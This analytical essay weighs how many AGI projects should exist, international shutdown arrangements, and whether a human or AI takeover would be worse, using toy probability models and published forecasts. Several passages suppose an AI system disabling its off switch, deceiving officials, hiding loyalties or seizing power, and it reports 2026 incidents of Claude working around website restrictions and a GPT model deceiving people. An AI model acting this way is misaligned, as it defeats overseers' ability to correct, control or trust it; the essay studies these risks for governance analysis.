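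The project's leaders could abuse it, as could a president who worked closely with them. Congress and the courts could try to intervene, but no other Western company would have comparable AI or as many experts able to spot an AI's hidden loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project to basic AI training and safety tests, and making it share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. They doubt these rules would hold once the project was very powerful. A company with competitors has to offer access to good AI to survive, while a monopoly would do so only because of a policy its leaders could change.

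The danger of having several AI projects depends largely on whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a reader compared each new project to another draw from Bostrom's urn, and argued that a misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, even if the aligned one came three months earlier. One of the authors replied that a single responsible company might save the others by finding and sharing a way to align AI. The author expected this benefit to outweigh the added risk for the next few years, but accepted that the reverse could be true once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

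Suppose each project has an independent 40 per cent chance of aligning its AI. With five projects, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but only a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. Five projects are then far better than one if a single success protects everybody, and far worse if a single failure is fatal. Real projects use similar methods and may well succeed or fail together, which would make their number less important. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and say that a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

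Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. This would strengthen the case for a coalition of democracies to run the project, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Voting shares would be fixed so that no country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens, and the arrangement would be temporary.

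Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and its partners would vote on a few major decisions. The United States would be more likely to accept this than an equal partnership. But if the data centres were on American soil and the United States ignored its partners' votes, they could do little about it.

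### An international body that its members can switch off

A 2026 multi-sovereign proposal tries to solve this problem by giving member states the means to stop the machines. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few closely monitored sites, and only it could develop the most capable systems. It could use its best AI for little besides safety research and defence against new weapons. The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. The Community began work a little over two years after the French government suggested it in May 1950.

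A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut the chips down remotely. Suppose there are 20 members with equal votes, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising a real danger. At least six would recognise it and stop the project 98 per cent of the time, while a majority would recognise it only 41 per cent of the time. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, at least six would wrongly stop the project about 1 per cent of the time. These figures are too optimistic if allies vote together.

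The organisation's leaders, or a group of states that took control of it, could abuse their position. Other members could then stop the chips from running without the leaders' consent, and a state with suitable missiles could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities. But a minority of members could also threaten to halt everyone's AI unless it received a larger share of the benefits.

If alignment failed under a single authority, governments would have only a few sites to shut down. However, a very capable AI system might disable the off switch or convince officials that nothing was wrong, and no independent project would have an equally capable AI to check whether that was true.

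The hardest part would be getting the United States and China to join. The proposal would have countries such as France and Britain press them to do so by warning that certain AI developments could lead to sabotage or, eventually, missile strikes. This would bring back the danger that the organisation is meant to remove, a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state. Better software could also let somebody build dangerous AI with chips outside the organisation's control.

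### Buterin's defensive strategy

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more worried about putting AI under one organisation. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central power. He called this strategy "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. It favours air filters and vaccines to protect against dangerous germs, for example, and more secure software to protect against hackers.

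Many people could misuse AI under this strategy, but their targets would be better protected, and other people with similar AI could resist anyone who tried to take control. The strategy works only if defence can keep up in every field where attack becomes easy, because a single weapon that nobody could block would defeat it. But air filters and vaccines would be useful even if Buterin were wrong about the rest, and Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first. They disagree mainly about what to do if it doesn't come first.

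Other AI systems might contain a single misaligned one, but if most were misaligned, a decentralised world would have trouble switching them all off. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested an emergency measure under which large AI computers would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approval would apply to all of these computers or none, so the bodies could slow AI everywhere but could not favour one user. Even this decentralised plan therefore includes some central control, though the bodies could do very little else with it.

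### The proposed Manchester Compact

Governments could also agree on common rules without sharing control of the technology. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

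Such an agreement would create no new monopoly, but it might not restrain an existing one, because a dictator with perfectly obedient AI has kept it under human control. Independent checks could help if they applied to governments' own systems and the inspectors could publish their findings. Countries might also sign the agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, prompt disclosure would let other companies look for the same fault in their own systems, but somebody would still need the power to shut the escaped system down.

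### How many holders there should be

Fewer holders mean fewer chances of an accident or deliberate misuse, but they also mean fewer parties able to stop a holder who abuses the technology. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose there are *n* holders, and each has a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe by accident or misuse and a chance *b* of trying to seize power. Any other holder has a chance *f* of failing to stop the attempt. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, as before, and

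chance of a successful seizure = [1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ] × *f*ⁿ⁻¹

With *a* at 2 per cent, *b* at 10 per cent and *f* at 30 per cent, the results are:

| Holders | Catastrophe | Successful seizure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% | Under 0.1% | 18.3% |

If both outcomes are equally bad, three holders are best. If each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe is 10 per cent, one holder is best, and if it is only 0.2 per cent, five or six are best. The real numbers are unknown and would change. Competition between holders could make accidents more likely, and holders who conspired would not check one another.

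Another assumption of the model is that only those who hold the technology can stop its abuse. People who can inspect or shut down a project but cannot use its most dangerous abilities add checks while creating few new chances of misuse. The multi-sovereign proposal and Buterin's emergency switch are both designed to do this.

### When transparency reduces both dangers

Transparency reduces both dangers when it lets outsiders judge a project without letting them copy it. A record of officials' instructions to a military AI system could expose preparations for a coup, and reports of failed safety tests could expose a system its developers cannot control. Publishing the system's weights would also inform outsiders, but it would give the technology to anyone.

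Outsiders must also be able to act on what they learn. An inspector who reports only to the head of the project cannot do much about abuse by that person. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowing how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous. Disclosing faults and safeguards widely is therefore usually safer than disclosing exactly how capable a system is, although a test of hacking ability may reveal both kinds of information.

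Tests for hidden loyalties can work against both dangers because testers look for any goal the model conceals, whether a plotter put it there or it arose by accident in training. Better computer security can keep a model away from terrorists and stop an insider from secretly altering it. Hadshar and Davidson recommend work on both problems whether there is one project or several. But security rules that keep out thieves can also keep out auditors, so a law that requires tight security should also guarantee auditors access.

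## Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

Some measures against one kind of takeover increase the risk of the other. Better alignment, for example, could make an AI takeover less likely but a human takeover more tempting. To choose between such measures, a government or funder needs some view of which kind of takeover would be worse and which is more likely.

Forethought pointed out in April 2025 that a human takeover and an AI takeover would begin in much the same way. In both, people develop superhuman AI, which then seizes power either for itself or for the small group that controls it. Forethought called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. It also thought that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that led in AI.

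### Davidson's case against human rulers

Tom Davidson had compared the two outcomes three months earlier, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He presented it as a rough note and said he leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

He began by observing that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while the chatbots of the time were patient, honest and kind. He attributed the difference to what people and AIs are rewarded for. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them during their own lives. AI developers can choose to reward good behaviour, and they can watch a model far more closely than any society watches its members.

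Davidson saw a weakness in this argument. Developers were running out of internet text, so he expected future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, where the reward depends on success. This training might produce a strong desire to solve hard problems or an aversion to missing deadlines. An AI system with those drives could use the future for something of almost no value to people. He suggested training programming systems in a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes checking whether they had been honest and considerate. This might make a takeover less likely, and less bad if it happened.

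The incidents of 2026 support his worry more than his optimism. Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, and GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people more than OpenAI would accept. Neither model showed any cruelty, but a chatbot's polite behavior in early 2025 is weak evidence of how a system able to seize a country would behave.

Readers raised a related objection in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. One argued that people also sound nicer than they act, and that AI systems might behave much like people if they faced the same temptations. The reader also doubted that anyone could detect selfishness in a system much cleverer than its overseers. The reply was that developers could start with roughly human-level systems and work up, presumably using each generation to help check the next. Nobody has shown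 that this works for superhuman systems. Another reader guessed from simulated games that Claude was probably more cooperative than the typical Western adult, but noted that the models had nothing to gain or lose.

Davidson's second argument is that a human ruler might be crueler than an AI. He expected anyone who seized the world to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. Such a person might torture enemies out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI system with alien goals would have no reason to. But he accepted that dictators do much of their harm to get or keep power. A ruler with no rivals and almost unlimited wealth would have less need to hurt anyone and might behave better after the takeover than before it, though this would not help the victims of a ruler who enjoyed hurting people.

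Davidson also thought competence was "a very big deal". A human ruler might mishandle threats from other powers, or carelessly develop one of the black-ball technologies that Bostrom warns about. An AI system able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would probably avoid such blunders. But Davidson acknowledged that a human ruler could ask an AI for advice. Competence also benefits everyone else only if the ruler's goals are tolerable, because a highly competent ruler with terrible goals would be harder to remove than a foolish one.

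### Selection for ruthlessness

Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover depends on the people and AI systems that would seize the world. These are probably worse than average, so even if the average AI system is nicer than the average person, an AI takeover would not necessarily be better.

Davidson drew a graph to show how this could reverse the ranking. Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a single score measures how good someone's values are, and scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Humans have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AI systems have a higher average, 1, but a spread of 3, because people know much less about what a future AI system will want. Only those that score below −1 seize power. For a group with average μ and spread σ, the average score among the seizers is

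μ − σ × φ(*t*) / Φ(*t*), where *t* = (−1 − μ) / σ

Here φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, and Φ(*t*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *t*. The table includes two smaller spreads for AI.

| Group | Average | Spread | Share that would seize power | Average among seizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI | 1 | 1 | 2% | −1.4 |
| AI | 1 | 2 | 16% | −2.1 |
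| AI | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |

With an AI spread of 3, AI systems are better than humans on average, but the ones that seize power are much worse than the humans who do. An AI takeover becomes worse than a human one once the AI spread is above about 1.25. If this model is right, even someone who is only slightly less sure about the values of AI than about those of people should expect an AI takeover to be worse.

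Davidson doubted the model because it assumes that bad values are the reason someone seizes power. A person or an AI system with admirable goals might also want to take over to achieve them. Respect for the law and for other people's freedom stops most people from doing so. In AI, the nearest equivalent is *corrigibility*, a willingness to let humans correct the system or shut it down. If an AI system seizes power, its developers have clearly failed to make it corrigible, but they may still have given it fairly good values.

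A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the same shares of each group seize power, 16 per cent of humans and 25 per cent of AI systems with a spread of 3, but they are now the ones with the least restraint. Let *r* be the correlation between restraint and good values, where 0 means that the two are unrelated and 1 means that they always go together. The average scores among seizers are then

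humans = −1.5 × *r*

AI = 1 − 3.8 × *r*

At a correlation of 1, these give the earlier result. At 0.2, the humans average −0.3 and the AI systems about +0.2, so an AI takeover would be better. The averages are equal at a correlation of about 0.44. The correlation may also differ between the groups. Ruthless people often have selfish goals too, while developers might succeed in teaching an AI system good values but fail to make it corrigible. If the correlation were 0.8 for humans and 0.2 for AI, humans who seized power would average −1.2, and AI systems that did would still average about +0.2.

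Nobody has measured either correlation. Davidson concluded that selection makes an AI takeover look worse, but by less than his graph suggests. One LessWrong reader thought his arguments actually pointed to human takeover being better on average, though with a lot of uncertainty.

### An AI that values nothing humans value

The main disagreement is about how alien an AI system's goals could be. Davidson thought the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI learn, so a system that seized power would probably still pursue something people could recognise, and most likely something broadly good.

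A critic in the comments replied that neural networks trained by trial and error routinely learn different goals from the ones their trainers intended. In one well-known type of example, a program meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers can usually work out what went wrong in a simple system. The critic expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe in human terms, but admitted having no strong evidence for this.

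Another reader pointed out that although the tumour program did not learn what its trainers wanted, it learned to detect rulers, which are an ordinary human concept. The example is therefore evidence against the idea that AI will want what people tell it to want, but much weaker evidence against the idea that its goals will be recognisable. The reader thought research into how language models work internally offered better evidence against Davidson. When researchers replace part of a model with something that does what their plain-English explanation says the part does, the model often stops working properly. Its concepts may therefore be less like human ones than they appear.

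But a recognisable goal can be worthless. A universe full of measuring rulers would be no better for people than one full of something they had no word for. Davidson's conclusion also depends on developers largely succeeding in giving AI good goals, which is hard to reconcile with their failure to stop it from seizing power.

The same critic argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants everyone dead. Many AI goals could lead to extinction even if the system had no hostility toward people, because people would be in the way. Someone replied that history offers little reassurance about human rulers, because every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he committed genocide, partly because he depended on its help. A ruler who could replace everyone with AI systems might prefer their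 company and kill almost everyone.

The critic thought this unlikely. Once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, whether love, admiration or fear, and machines might not satisfy them. As long as people survived, they could also hope for better times. That hope would be much weaker under a ruler who had achieved lock-in, but it is still a reason to expect human rulers to leave more of value than an AI system with random goals would.

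The comparison then depends on how bad cruelty is. On a scale where an empty universe is worth 0, a future controlled by an indifferent AI system would be worth about 0, and one controlled by a sadistic ruler could be worth far less. Suppose a human takeover has a 70 per cent chance of a tolerable future worth 40, a 25 per cent chance of one worth nothing, and a 5 per cent chance of widespread torture. Suppose an AI takeover has a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 50 and an 80 per cent chance of one worth nothing, for an expected value of 10. The human takeover is better if torture is worth −100, because its expected value is then 23, but worse if torture is worth −500, which lowers its expected value to 3.

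### How likely each takeover is

In November 2026 nonplus estimated a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people would end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate, written for Forethought's newsletter, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

To reach it, nonplus listed the main routes to such an outcome and gave each a probability. The largest two are these:

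- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already face few checks at home and might now face none abroad.
- The head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company.

In the second route, a partnership could be more dangerous than either partner alone. nonplus gives company leaders acting alone only about an 8 per cent chance, mainly because their own government could stop them. A president who joined the plot would remove much of that obstacle and gain AI that could replace unwilling soldiers and officials.

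Most of the 23 per cent comes from routes that involve a head of government. These routes add up to about 15 per cent, assuming that every route involves one unless it relies on company leaders alone. The percentages can be added because only one group can end up in control.

The numbers are partly gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. Breaking a forecast into steps can expose a weak assumption, but it can also magnify errors. If a route has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole route has a chance of about 6 per cent. Putting each step at 60 per cent raises that to 13 per cent, about twice as much, though hardly anyone could defend the difference between 50 and 60 per cent with evidence.

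The cut-off of 25 people also matters, because a ruling party of 500 would not count towards the 23 per cent but could be almost as bad for everyone else. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about 80,000 Hours' work on the subject, explains that some people worry mainly about one or a few rulers, while others worry about hundreds or thousands with unchecked power.

Many more people have estimated the danger from AI itself. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) collects several recent estimates of P(doom), the probability of a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook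 (AIRO), a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems as forecasters, and they gave much lower odds.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| AIRO | AI kills about a billion people | By 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| AIRO | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | No fixed date, if aligned superintelligence arrives this century | 23% |

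Other forecasts are far higher. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with something like current methods. It also quotes Hinton in 2024 as putting the "existential threat" above 50 per cent. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and extinction by default, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez. He gives humanity a 25 to 30 per cent chance of a better future, with international agreements and democratic control over the values of superintelligent systems.

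Survey results fall between these extremes. In their model of a moratorium, Roussel and colleagues used a risk of 15 per cent, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent.

None of these figures is exactly the probability of an AI takeover. A terrorist who used AI to design a germ might kill a billion people without any AI system seizing power. Conversely, an AI system might take over and leave everyone alive, an outcome that a forecast of extinction would not include.

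AIRO's figure for 2050 also includes the possibility that superintelligence has not arrived by then, while the 23 per cent assumes that it does arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, although many researchers now expect this sooner. If superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2050, and a catastrophe on this scale would require it, then a forecast of 5 per cent overall is consistent with a forecast of 10 per cent given superintelligence.

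### Combining the estimates

Let *q* be the probability of an AI takeover if superintelligence arrives this century. The 23 per cent applies only where alignment succeeds. If every world without an AI takeover is such a world, the chance of a human takeover is

0.23 × (1 − *q*)

The two are equally likely when *q* is about 19 per cent. Below that, a human takeover is more likely. The expected losses are equal if an AI takeover is *k* times as bad as a human one, where

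*k* = 0.23 × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 15 per cent instead of 23, to cover only the routes that involve a head of government.

| Chance of AI takeover (*q*) | Chance of human takeover | *k*, all routes | *k*, head of government only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.8% | 23 | 15 |
| 5% | 21.9% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 20.7% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 18.4% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
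| 50% | 11.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If an AI takeover has a 10 per cent chance, it must be about 2.1 times as bad as a human takeover to be the larger danger. If only heads of government are counted, it must be about 1.4 times as bad, and the two are equally likely when *q* is about 13 per cent. On either count, someone who accepts Davidson's view that a human takeover would be worse should worry more about human takeover. Someone who accepts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view of the odds should worry more about AI, unless a human takeover would be many times worse.

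Every input to these calculations is a judgement, and the 23 per cent comes from one pseudonymous writer. If the true figure could be anything from 5 to 50 per cent, the two takeovers could be equally likely at any *q* from about 5 to 33 per cent. Most numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe fall inside that range, so on present evidence nobody can say with much confidence which takeover is more likely.

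The political half of the calculation may be less reliable than the technical half. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the technical predictions came true, including the progress from chatbots to AI agents, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. The chance of a human takeover depends heavily on how presidents, courts and armies behave. Skill at technical forecasting helps more in estimating the chance of an AI takeover, but there is no past AI takeover to check those estimates against.

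Harford's more basic complaint is that predictions of human extinction cannot be tested by the method Tetlock used to improve forecasting, which was to make people define an event, set a deadline and wait to see who was right. AIRO partly avoids this problem by including predictions of smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, which would show how accurate its forecasters are. The same method could help with human takeovers. Forecasters could predict, for example, whether a government will use AI to defy a court or whether an army will buy robots that obey one person. Success on such questions would not prove that anyone could forecast a world dictatorship, but repeated failure would be a good reason to ignore forecasts of one.

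Multiplying an average probability by an average severity can also mislead, because the two may rise together. One LessWrong reader pointed out that if alignment is hard, an AI takeover becomes more likely and the AI's values are probably worse. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, with a 4 per cent risk of an AI takeover that would do 50 units of harm, or hard, with a 36 per cent risk of one that would do 150. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average harm is 100, which suggests an expected loss of 20. The true figure is

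0.5 × 0.04 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.36 × 150 = 28

The calculation also leaves out a future in which nobody seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system or person aiming for it. Companies that replaced workers with AI would grow richer and could use the money to sway governments and public opinion, which would make it harder to protect the workers who were left. If *q* is 10 per cent, the two takeovers have a combined chance of about 31 per cent, and the remaining 69 per cent includes this outcome as well as all the good ones.

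### Whether better alignment could backfire

If human takeover is a serious danger, solving alignment might seem harmful because it would give dictators obedient AI. A LessWrong reader argued that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average future under human control with the average under AI control, rather than assume the human one is good.

On the figures used here, reducing the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 10 per cent raises the chance of a human takeover from 18.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each percentage point cut from the chance of an AI takeover adds only 0.23 points to the chance of a human one, because most worlds with aligned AI do not end in a takeover. Better alignment is therefore worthwhile unless a human takeover would be more than about 4.3 times as bad as an AI takeover. Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, but he does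 not estimate how much worse.

Another reader added that the comparison should be between worlds where developers only just fail to solve alignment and worlds where they only just succeed, since those are the ones that extra research could change. An AI system that seized power after a near miss might keep some human values, so preventing its takeover would achieve less than preventing an average one. If its rule would be only a tenth as bad as a human dictator's, and the 23 per cent still applied, the extra research would do more harm than good. If measures that make coups harder cut the 23 per cent to 5, alignment research would then be worth doing unless a human takeover was more than 20 times as bad as an AI takeover.
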